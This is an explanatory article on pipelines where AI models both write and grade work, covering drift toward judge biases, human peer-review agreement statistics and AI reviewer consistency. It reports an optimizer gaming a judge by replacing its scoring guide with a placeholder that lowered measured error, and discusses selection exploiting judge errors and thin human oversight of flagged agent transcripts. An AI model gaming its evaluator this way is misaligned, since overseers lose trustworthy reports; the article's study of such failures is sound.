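# When AI grades AI with no humans in the loop

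## Pipelines in which models write and models grade

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text and computer code. Developers and researchers also use them to grade text and code, for example to pick the better of two answers, mark an essay, or recommend whether a conference should accept a paper. Increasingly, a single process combines both uses: one model writes, a second model (or a second copy of the first) scores the result, and the scores determine what readers see or what the next model is trained on. It is an open question whether the output of such a process improves over time or only becomes better suited to its grader, and there is evidence on both sides.

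The *generator* is the model that produces the work. An *AI judge* is a language model that scores, ranks or accepts work, and one that judges scientific papers is usually called an *AI reviewer*. An *outside check* is a signal that does not come from a model's opinion, such as whether a program runs or crashes, a laboratory result, a machine-checked proof, or a grade from a person who does not know who wrote the work. A pipeline is *closed* when models both produce and select the work and no person or outside check affects the selection. Few real pipelines are closed from end to end, but many have closed stages.

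### One round of the loop

The generator produces several candidates, such as ten drafts of a summary. The judge scores each one, and a selection rule keeps the best and discards the rest. The selected candidates then become training data for the generator, starting drafts for the next round, or published text that later models will read.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop of this kind from commercial practice, in which the system being improved was itself a judge. The judge, a model, rated code from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. Its ratings differed from existing reference ratings for the same code by 0.96 points on average. A second model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and the pipeline kept whichever version reduced the error.

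In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder string. With no criteria to apply, the judge returned prose without ratings. The software could not parse it and fell back to a default rating of 3 on every quality. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's earlier 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell to 0.92 and the pipeline selected the placeholder as the best scoring guide. The episode shows that a selection rule keeps whatever improves the measured score, regardless of the cause. It is not evidence about how AI judges rate, because the 3s came from the software default.

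### Three forms of judging, and the human original

In pairwise choice, the judge sees two answers to the same request and names the better one. The task is simple because the judge needs no fixed standard, but the verdict is only relative, so the winning answer can still be poor. Ranking ten candidates by comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons.

In scoring, the judge gives each candidate a number, like the 1-to-5 ratings in Wahi's code reviews, and needs to read each candidate only once. But one judge's 4 may be another's 3, and a judge that gives nearly everything a 4 does little to tell candidates apart.

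A rubric breaks quality into written requirements, which the judge checks one at a time. In Wahi's tests on commercial contracts, each case came with a written assertion, and the output passed if an AI judge agreed that it satisfied the assertion. For a set of compliance tests, Wahi had software do most of the grading. A model had to decide whether a contract clause broke a rule, quote the offending words and give a reason. Software compared the decision with a human reviewer's, and passed the quotation if at least half of all the words in the model's and reviewer's passages combined appeared in both. The AI judge graded only the reason. A rubric can therefore leave the judge much less room for opinion, but the output gets no credit for strengths the rubric's author did not think to list.

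Peer review is the human process that AI reviewers imitate or replace. At a journal, an editor rejects some submissions at once and sends the rest to specialists, often two or three, who write reports and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor then decides, often after a round of revision that lasts months. Conferences, the main outlet in computer science, work to a deadline and receive all the papers together. Several reviewers score each paper numerically, the authors reply, and a senior reviewer weighs the scores and the discussion before the organizers settle the list of accepted papers. Some venues hide the authors' names from the reviewers. Here too the verdicts affect later work, because accepted papers help their authors get jobs and grants, and newcomers learn from them what a publishable paper looks like.

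### How closed the real cases are

Training on AI feedback comes nearest to a closed loop. A model writes two answers, a judge model picks one, and training makes the first model more likely to produce answers like the one picked. This happens many thousands of times without a person reading the answers. People still write the judge's instructions and test the finished model.

Self-improving agents are models that carry out tasks in several steps and revise their own instructions between attempts. Wahi's loops are an example. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 code directories in the reference set. For the other 39, Wahi used the ratings of a model tuned until it came within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. Most of the "human" standard in that loop was therefore another model's estimate of the engineers' scores. Wahi acknowledges this and explains that the alternative was to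 have no benchmark at all.

Research agents with built-in reviewers vary more. The AI Scientist, a series of systems that generate machine-learning papers from idea to write-up, drew attention when one of three papers from its second version scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But people had picked the field and which outputs to submit. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, removed both human choices, apart from a sentence or two pointing the agent toward societal problems and open data. The research agent, an OpenAI model, wrote candidate questions, scored them on seven qualities and chose one by its total on five of those qualities. Another OpenAI model criticized the top five candidates. After the first draft, a reviewer built on Anthropic's Claude reran the study from its records and wrote a review with a verdict, six scores and numbered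 findings. The agent then had two hours to revise.

In Fujimura's system, the choice of question had no outside check, since the agent produced the scores itself and nothing enforced them. Fujimura reported all five runs, good or bad, so no judge's verdict decided which papers readers saw. The reviewer also had more than its own judgment to rely on, because the rerun showed whether the reported numbers could be reproduced. Fujimura still used models to assess the papers' overall quality, and AI reviewers from two further model families placed them at or near workshop level.

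Conferences with AI reviewers have so far kept people at the end of the review process. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 conference for papers with AI first authors, where three AI reviewers cut 253 papers to 79 before any human expert read one. Human experts could correct the AI reviewers' acceptances but mostly not their rejections.

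### A measurement that a model grades

A model's judgment can matter even when it isn't used to select anything. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed figures that would let the public track how much AI systems now contribute to building their successors. The figure that made headlines on September 17, 2026, was Claude's share of the company's own research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

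*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part. A separate Claude judge then assigned each a level on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated at the collaboration level or higher, and none was rated fully autonomous.

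Claude did part of the work, described how the work gets done and graded the description. If Claude models overestimate or underestimate their own contribution, the error can enter both the description and the grade, and using a separate copy as judge does not remove it. A steady error would distort the 26% more than the rise since February, because it would have affected both months. But the rise could also be unreliable, because the figure counts only work above a threshold. If much of the work sits just below that threshold, a slightly generous judge can raise the total a lot.

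The closest outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It used performance data, computing and staffing records, surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with some 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's findings make a large role for Claude more plausible, but they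 do not test the 26% figure, since a laboratory can double its pace with many different divisions of labour. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor such figures themselves.

An error in this estimate can mislead readers, but it does not grow with repetition, because the ratings train nothing and select nothing.

### The argument for drift

*Drift* is the movement of output, over repeated rounds, toward traits the judge rewards apart from quality. The argument that closed pipelines drift has four premises:

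1. An AI judge's score mixes quality with other traits, such as length, polish or a confident tone.
2. AI judges share these leanings, and generators readily produce the traits.
3. The verdicts shape what the generators produce next.
4. Nothing outside the loop corrects the verdicts.

If all four conditions hold, each round keeps work with slightly more of the rewarded traits than the last, and the generator shifts toward those traits even if nobody intends it. People disagree about how far the conditions hold in practice.

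Wahi gives an example of a mixed score. The AI judges of code gave too much credit for idiomatic naming, clean structure and descriptive comments, and too little weight to defects that a reader can find only by working out what the program will do when it runs. The mistake is easy to miss because tidy code is often good code. It becomes harmful when a generator learns to make code tidy without making it good.

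Averaging the scores of a panel of judges removes most of the errors peculiar to individual judges, but it doesn't remove a *shared bias*, an error that many judges make in the same direction. When judges share a bias, a larger panel makes the wrong answer more consistent. Judges probably do share biases, because developers train their models on overlapping text by similar methods. Generators are trained the same way, so they may, without being prompted, produce the traits that judges favour.

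Fujimura's development runs are a small example of how criteria can shape output. When one version of the instructions encouraged "problems of the AI era" and awarded points for them, 9 of 16 candidate questions from a Claude model and 8 of 11 from an OpenAI model concerned AI or tools for AI, and both runs went on to study AI tools. Fujimura reports these only as observations because other parts of the instructions also changed between versions. The generator also received the criterion as a plain instruction, whereas in training it would learn the criterion through thousands of small adjustments, which are harder to read.

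The argument depends most on the absence of correction. Wahi's empty scoring guide won because the pipeline checked only the error figure, and Wahi concludes that, in general, a search process selects for a judge's errors instead of averaging them out. Having a human somewhere in the process does not always help much. According to IT之家, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring of its AI agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a person. Some fields have better protection, such as machine-checked proofs, whose validity does not depend on any judge's taste, but literature reviews and policy essays have no equivalent.

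### The case that selection helps

Human review is a poor standard. Referees who read the same paper often disagree, so luck decides part of the outcome, and committees have a reputation for preferring safe work to unusual work. Much of the argument for drift also applies to human reviewers. They reward polish and famous names, they have similar training and follow the same fashions, and authors write to please them. Science has made progress for decades despite these flaws. An AI judge would be an improvement if it were less noisy or less biased than the people it replaces, or good enough to review work that nobody would otherwise have time to read.

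Simple statistics also give a reason to expect gains. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts: quality, with variance 1; an irrelevant trait the judge favours, with variance 0.5; and random error, also with variance 0.5. The score then has variance 2, and its correlation with quality is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The top scorer among ten candidates lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean score. Its expected quality is therefore 1.54 × 0.71, or about 1.09 standard deviations above the average candidate, a large gain given that half the score's variance is unrelated to quality. The irrelevant trait also rises, by about 0.77 of its own standard deviations, so on these assumptions one round of selection both improves the work and starts a drift towards the trait the judge favours.

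Some evidence from practice supports this. Anthropic runs a Claude reviewer over every proposed change to its code. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that, in the company's retrospective analysis, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site, bugs that skilled engineers had missed. The catch rate doesn't show how many sound changes the reviewer would have held up, but it does show that the reviewer can find substantive faults, not just stylistic ones. Fujimura's AI reviewer recomputed every first draft, which few human referees have time to do, and found problems of interpretation that the research agent then fixed.

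Both sides can accept that a judge's score partly reflects quality and partly reflects other things. The harder disagreement is about later rounds, when the easy improvements are gone. A generator that can no longer produce a sounder paper may still be able to produce a longer or more confident one, and a judge that gives higher scores for length and confidence will keep raising its score. How soon a pipeline reaches that point depends on how much of the score reflects quality to begin with and how easily the generator can increase the rest.

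## How often human reviewers disagree

Long before language models reviewed papers, researchers were asking how much of a reviewer's score reflects the paper's quality. Nobody has an independent measure of that quality when a paper is submitted, so researchers usually give the same paper to two or more reviewers and compare their verdicts.

This method measures *agreement*, which is how closely the verdicts of two graders, or of one grader on two occasions, match on the same work. *Validity* is how closely a verdict tracks the quality it is supposed to measure. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, illustrate the difference with two committees that accept papers based on their number of references. The committees would agree with each other but still choose badly.

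The scores of two copies of the imaginary judge from the previous section would correlate at 0.75, because both copies favour the same irrelevant trait and their scores would differ only in random error. But quality would account for only half the variance of each score.

Agreement between reviewers limits how valid their scores can be. If two equally good reviewers' scores correlate at r, and their errors are independent, neither reviewer's scores can correlate with quality at more than √r. For journal reviewers, r is typically 0.34, so the limit is 0.58. A single reviewer's score therefore deserves limited trust when agreement is low, and even high agreement doesn't show that the reviewers are right.

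### Measuring agreement

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether two reviewers' scores rise and fall together. It doesn't measure how harsh each reviewer is. If one reviewer always scores two points below another, their scores correlate perfectly, even though the harsher reviewer may reject papers that the other accepts.

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, can count such differences in severity as disagreement. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, define it as the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the things under review:

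ICC = B / (B + W)

B is the variance between papers, and W is the variance among different reviewers' scores for the same paper. If W is twice B, the ICC is one third. Averaging the scores of n reviewers divides W by n, so with three reviewers the ICC of the average rises to 1 / (1 + 2/3), or 0.6. The ICC also falls when the papers become more alike, even if the reviewers are no more erratic than before.

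For yes-or-no verdicts, the usual statistic is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance. Suppose two reviewers each accept 10 papers out of 100:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| A rejects | 7 | 83 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The reviewers match on 86 papers, which sounds like strong agreement. But two people who each picked ten papers at random would match on about 82, since they would both reject 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both accept one (0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the reviewers fill:

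κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The result depends heavily on the acceptance rate. If each reviewer had accepted half the papers, the same 86 matches would have given a kappa of 0.72.

Some researchers think kappa makes reviewers look worse than they are. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of the German journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt International, argues for alternative statistics and reports that reviewers agreed substantially about acceptance, though not about rejection. The objection has some merit, but in the table above only 3 of A's 10 choices are also B's, so an author hoping for acceptance would probably find the low kappa a better guide than the 86 matches.

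### Journals and funding agencies

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) is the broadest summary for journals, combining 70 agreement statistics from 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts in total. The average ICC for a single reviewer was 0.34. The average kappa was 0.17, which means that agreement exceeded chance by 17% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. The paper incorrectly describes this as agreement on 17% more manuscripts than chance would predict.

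The true figures may be even lower. Larger studies found less agreement: the predicted ICC fell from 0.40 in a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 in a study of 500. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies were published mainly when they had found high agreement. The team found no significant difference in agreement between disciplines, or between journals that hid authors' names and those that did not.

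Grant reviewers do about as well. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. After exclusions, the ICC for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 depending on the funder. The ICC for the average of all an application's reviews, usually three to five, was 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, found a single-review ICC of 0.26 across 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund.

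Human reviewers don't always disagree. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) reports high agreement among experts who assessed proposals for European Union research fellowships and networks, even before the experts met to discuss them.

The most pessimistic result comes from an experiment that imitated grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues analysed 83 ratings of 25 real proposals and estimated the ICC at zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. They concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research.

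However, all 25 proposals had won NIH funding, some after revision. Erosheva and colleagues object that reviewers will struggle to separate proposals that are all good. In 2,076 NIH applications across the full range of quality, they found an ICC of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. The estimate fell to zero once they had excluded about the worst-scoring third of applications.

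The objection explains much of the zero, but perhaps not all. Erosheva and colleagues picked the top applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. This shrinks the differences between applications more than selection by an earlier panel would. If an earlier panel had picked the top 18%, roughly the share the NIH funded, using the average score of three reviewers, a simple model with normally distributed scores predicts an ICC of about 0.21 among those applications. That is low, but still above the interval Pier and colleagues reported. The safest conclusion is that NIH reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones but have great difficulty ranking the strong ones.

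### Reviewing the same paper twice

A more direct test than comparing individual reviewers is to repeat the whole process, including the decision by the editor or panel. Cole, Cole and Simon did this with proposals to the US National Science Foundation in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981). In *Peer-Review Practices of Psychological Journals* (1982), Peters and Ceci resubmitted published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and institutions. Most of the articles went unrecognized, and the journals rejected most of those.

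The famous Peters and Ceci result is hard to interpret. The invented names removed any advantage the original authors had from working at well-known universities, so the rejections could reflect a bias towards prestige as easily as chance. Selective journals also reject most submissions, so an article that luck helped the first time would probably be rejected the second time, even under its original names.

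NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has since run two larger experiments that avoid the problem of changed names. In 2014 the organizers, Cortes and Lawrence, chose about a tenth of submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. The 2021 organizers repeated the experiment on more than five times as many papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Each committee in 2021 had its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair, none of whom knew that a second copy of the paper existed.

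| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of decisions that differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee did not match | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The last two percentages describe the same split decisions. In 2021 the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other accepted 195, for a total of 401 acceptances. Each disagreement involved one acceptance, so for 203 of the 401 acceptances, or 50.6%, the other committee rejected the paper. The first percentage is much lower because it also counts the 580 papers that neither committee accepted. When a conference accepts less than a quarter of its submissions, two committees can agree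 on most papers by both rejecting them.

If two committees each accepted 22.7% of papers at random, they would disagree on 35.1% of papers, and each would reject 77.3% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees' rates were both about 35% lower than these, and kappa measures this proportional reduction. A different committee would have had about an even chance of rejecting an accepted paper and a 14.9% chance of accepting a rejected one.

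The 580 papers in the 2021 analysis include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The analysis counts those as agreement, although no committee finished reviewing them. Leaving them out would raise the share of differing decisions to 26.6%. For another 50 papers, authors replied only to the reviewers who had been kinder to them, but this can't explain much of the disagreement because the conference accepted only two of those papers.

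Greater selectivity did not make the choices more reliable. NeurIPS marks its most promising papers for talks or "spotlights". One committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers and the other picked 25, with only three in common, barely better than chance. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports a similar pattern in grant review, where pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of poorer applications but only 33–35% of top-scoring ones. Part of that gap is expected by chance, as at NeurIPS, because most applications fall below the line, and part probably comes from the difficulty of ranking good work.

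### Do higher scores predict more influential papers?

The best available evidence on whether reviewer scores are valid comes from tracking papers for several years after the decision. In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations for papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 and compared the logarithm of each count with the paper's average reviewer score. The correlation was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

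Citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Papers on fashionable topics and useful tools attract more of them, while careful work in a small field may get few. The accepted papers also had a narrower range of scores, which lowers any correlation, as Erosheva and colleagues explain. Even so, reviewers' scores barely predicted which accepted papers would matter to other researchers. Their answers to a separate question, on whether a paper might have a major impact, predicted citations slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25, perhaps because they feel surer of clearly written papers.

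Funding decisions give a similar result. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed 102,740 funded grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20%. They found that a grant's exact score was a poor predictor of its productivity. These scores also covered a narrow range, but funding agencies have to choose within that range.

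### What an acceptance signals now

NeurIPS had the same level of disagreement in 2021 as in 2014, despite having more than five times as many submissions. At ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, agreement appears to have fallen as the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 for the 2023 conference to 40,458 for 2027. Using first-round ratings from the 2023 to 2027 conferences, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' underlying opinions of the same paper fell from 0.27 to 0.19.

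To see how this affects decisions, they simulated conferences with the same noise, rating scale and number of reviews as the real ones. In the simulations, 13% of papers in the top tenth by quality were rejected for 2023 and 25% for 2027. A new set of reviewers would have accepted 56% of the same papers in 2023 and 47% in 2027, compared with 32% if the conference chose at random. The simulated decisions use first-round ratings alone, and "quality" means only the judgment that many independent reviewers would share, so a mistake common to all reviewers would count as quality.

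Disagreement among reviewers of the same paper fell slightly from 2023 to 2025, so careless reviewing does not seem to be the main cause. Over the same period, the estimated variance between papers fell by a third, and ratings of 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% of the total to 7.8%. With more papers close to the threshold, ordinary differences of opinion decided more cases. The ratings can't show whether submissions had become more mediocre or reviewers more reluctant to praise.

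Most of the drop from 2026 to 2027 came from two changes to the review process. ICLR moved from six rating levels to four, and the average paper had about three reviews instead of nearly four. In the model, these changes account for 4.7 of the 5.4 percentage points by which the accepted list got worse. Returning to 3.9 reviews per paper would take about 33,000 more reviews, but would raise the share of accepted papers that belong on the list only from 58.5% to 60.8%.

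Arbuzov and colleagues also studied how scores change after authors reply and reviewers talk. For papers that stayed in the 2025 conference, the correlation between two reviews rose from 0.15 to 0.33, mostly because reviewers who had given low ratings raised them. When the researchers simulated these changes without giving reviewers new information, agreement rose but the list of selected papers got worse. Real replies sometimes contain new information, so the simulation does not prove that discussion is harmful, but it shows that closer scores after a discussion are weak evidence of better judgment.

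Experiments with more than one panel support the same caution. At NeurIPS in 2021, the average scores of the two committees correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports results from mock NIH panels using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, it was 0.67 among members of the same panel but −0.05 between different panels.

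### Noise, or different things noticed

One common explanation for disagreement is noise, meaning that reviewers are tired, hurried or unsure and would give different scores on another day. Another is that reviewers notice different things, so a theorist and an experimentalist who disagree about a paper may both be right. Averaging scores raises reliability in either case, so the improvement can't show which explanation is right.

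Reviewers disagree mostly because they have different opinions of particular pieces of work, and only a little because some are harsher than others. Cortes and Lawrence split NeurIPS reviewers' scores into three parts. The part shared by everyone who read the paper had a variance of 1.28, the part due to each reviewer's general severity had a variance of 0.24, and the part due to that reviewer's opinion of that particular paper had a variance of 1.27. In the Norwegian data, stable habits of individual reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in how much reviewers disagreed.

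Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main cause of disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that experts would agree more, but reviews by subject specialists showed about 15% more disagreement than others, although specialists may also get the hardest applications. Reviewers responsible for an in-depth review disagreed about 6% less, so effort seems to help a little. Beygelzimer and colleagues also discuss a survey of NeurIPS authors, in which co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time. Misreading is unlikely to explain this, since they wrote the papers.

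After the 2021 experiment, the organizers showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Some of the split decisions arose because one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. The responses covered fewer than half of these papers, and the chairs who answered may have been more diligent than those who didn't.

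Written reviews also differ in content. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar reviews of the same paper were for 60 ICLR papers, on a scale where 1 means essentially the same text. Human reviews averaged 0.811 and AI reviews 0.882. The measure reflects wording as well as substance, but the gap was wider for the sections on weaknesses and questions alone. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that the NIH reviewers were individually consistent but differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score. On that account, much of the useful information is in the comments, and converting them into scores adds a good deal of noise.

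Disagreement among reviewers affects how an editor should combine their reviews. Suppose a paper has a fatal error, and each reviewer has a 40% chance of spotting it, independently of the others. At least one of three reviewers will find it 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). If the conference rejects only when a majority objects, it will catch the error 35% of the time, which is worse than relying on one reviewer. An editor who reads the reports and checks the most serious objection, instead of only counting votes, can get most of the benefit of having three reviewers. If all three reviewers always noticed the same things, they would catch the error 40% of the time, whether the editor acted on a single objection or required a majority.

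Most of the evidence is consistent with two sources of disagreement. A large share comes from papers near the acceptance threshold, where small differences in taste or attention can change the decision, and some comes from reviewers noticing real faults or merits that others missed. None of these studies can measure the two shares exactly, because that would require the same reviewers to judge the same papers again without remembering their first verdict.

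Reviewers' errors can do less harm when they are independent, even if they add no information. Cortes and Lawrence note that inconsistent mistakes may stop a conference from always excluding the same type of paper, which matters if reviewers are wary of unusual work. They traced 427 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to publication elsewhere. A paper with a one-in-four chance at each venue has a 58% chance of acceptance by at least one of three if the decisions are independent. If all three venues relied on a judge with the same fixed dislike of the paper, resubmitting it would not help.

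## How far AI judges agree with people and with each other

In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace the people who compare chatbots' answers. Their test set, MT-Bench, had 80 questions, each with a follow-up. When picking the better of two answers, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, agreed with a human expert 85% of the time. Two human experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. The result helped make AI judges a standard tool in AI development.

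Those figures leave out ties. With ties included, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and the experts and 63% between experts. Later work showed the result doesn't carry over to every task. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, recount that agreement with people varies a lot with the model, the material and the wording of the prompt.

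Scientific papers are a harder test for AI judges than chatbot answers, because human reviewers of papers agree so little with each other. A judge that gives a paper the same score every time may still disagree with other models, and models that agree with each other may still disagree with people.

### Repeating a verdict

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can give the same paper different scores. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland measured this with nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 ICLR papers, repeating each review ten times under identical conditions. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave all ten reviews the same score for 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for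 91.5% to 100% of papers.

Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard, though Voss treats missing it as a failure at a reviewer's most basic task. If each paper's scores fell on at most two whole numbers, any two runs of GPT-6-Sol would give the same score to between 78% and 89% of papers. The lower figure assumes that the 43.5% of papers whose scores varied split evenly between two scores (0.565 + 0.435/2). The higher figure assumes that every paper is equally likely to vary and gets its usual score 94.4% of the time (0.944¹⁰ ≈ 0.565). Nobody has comparable figures for human reviewers, who would remember the paper from one scoring to the next.

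Other models are less consistent. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had several models review each of ten papers ten times. A model's scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 rating points for four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. That is about as large as the spread between different human reviewers of the same paper at NeurIPS in 2014.

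Random variation matters most near a threshold. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), an AI grader scored each of 435 scripts out of 40 four times. Only 49% of the scripts got the same total every time, but just 5.3% passed in some runs and failed in others. The average score of that 5.3% was almost exactly the pass mark.

A judge can also be highly repeatable because it rejects everything. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, compared two judges over four runs. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade each time, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet Claude was slightly more consistent on the individual requirements, at 94.9% to GPT-6 Astra's 89.7% on one rubric. A submission had to meet every requirement to pass, so one changed answer could reverse the overall grade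 unless the submission was also failing other requirements. GPT-6 Astra never passed a submission on both of the main tests, which made its later verdicts perfectly consistent.

Averaging scores from several runs of the same judge reduces random variation but doesn't correct the judge's consistent biases. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, and found that its single ratings had an intraclass correlation of only 0.417 across repeat runs. With scores of 6 or more counted as acceptances, kappa with the real decisions was about 0.05, and extra runs didn't improve it because the model's scores were too high for that cut-off. Choosing a threshold that rejected the right share of papers raised kappa to 0.288 with a single run.

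A new version of a model can change those habits. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 assess the same 57 ICLR submissions. Their rankings were similar (correlation 0.73), but the shares of papers they would accept differed by 44 percentage points. When Guo told the models that the conference accepts 30% of papers, the gap was still large, at 79 points. A conference that set its acceptance threshold using one version could therefore accept a very different number of papers after an update.

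### Agreement with human reviewers

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez compared three models with the human reviewers of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A third of the papers were rejected, a third accepted as posters and a third selected for oral presentation, an honour that went to only 224 papers that year. The researchers matched the groups by topic and removed any sign of the decision from the files. Each model reviewed each paper once, using ICLR's six rating levels from 0 to 10. The median ratings were:

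| | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers' average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none rated oral papers significantly higher than posters. GPT-5.4 and Claude rated the oral papers lower than people did, while Gemini rated papers in every group higher than people did. No model used either end of the scale, though human reviewers used both.

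The comparison favours the human reviewers in two ways. Their ratings helped determine which papers became orals, and the study averages several people's ratings but uses a single rating from each model, on a scale with steps of two. Selection for the top tier is also unreliable, since the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 barely agreed on which papers deserved it. The models' failure to pick out the orals is therefore weak evidence that they can't recognize excellent work. The narrow range of their scores is a more practical problem, because a judge that gives most of the best papers a 6 is little help to a conference that needs to rank them.

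ICLR's newer scale has only four levels, and the models almost always use just two of them. Guo collected 475 reviews of ICLR 2027 submissions, written by 20 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Of these, 473 (99.6%) gave a 2 or a 3, compared with 60 of 72 human reviews (83%).

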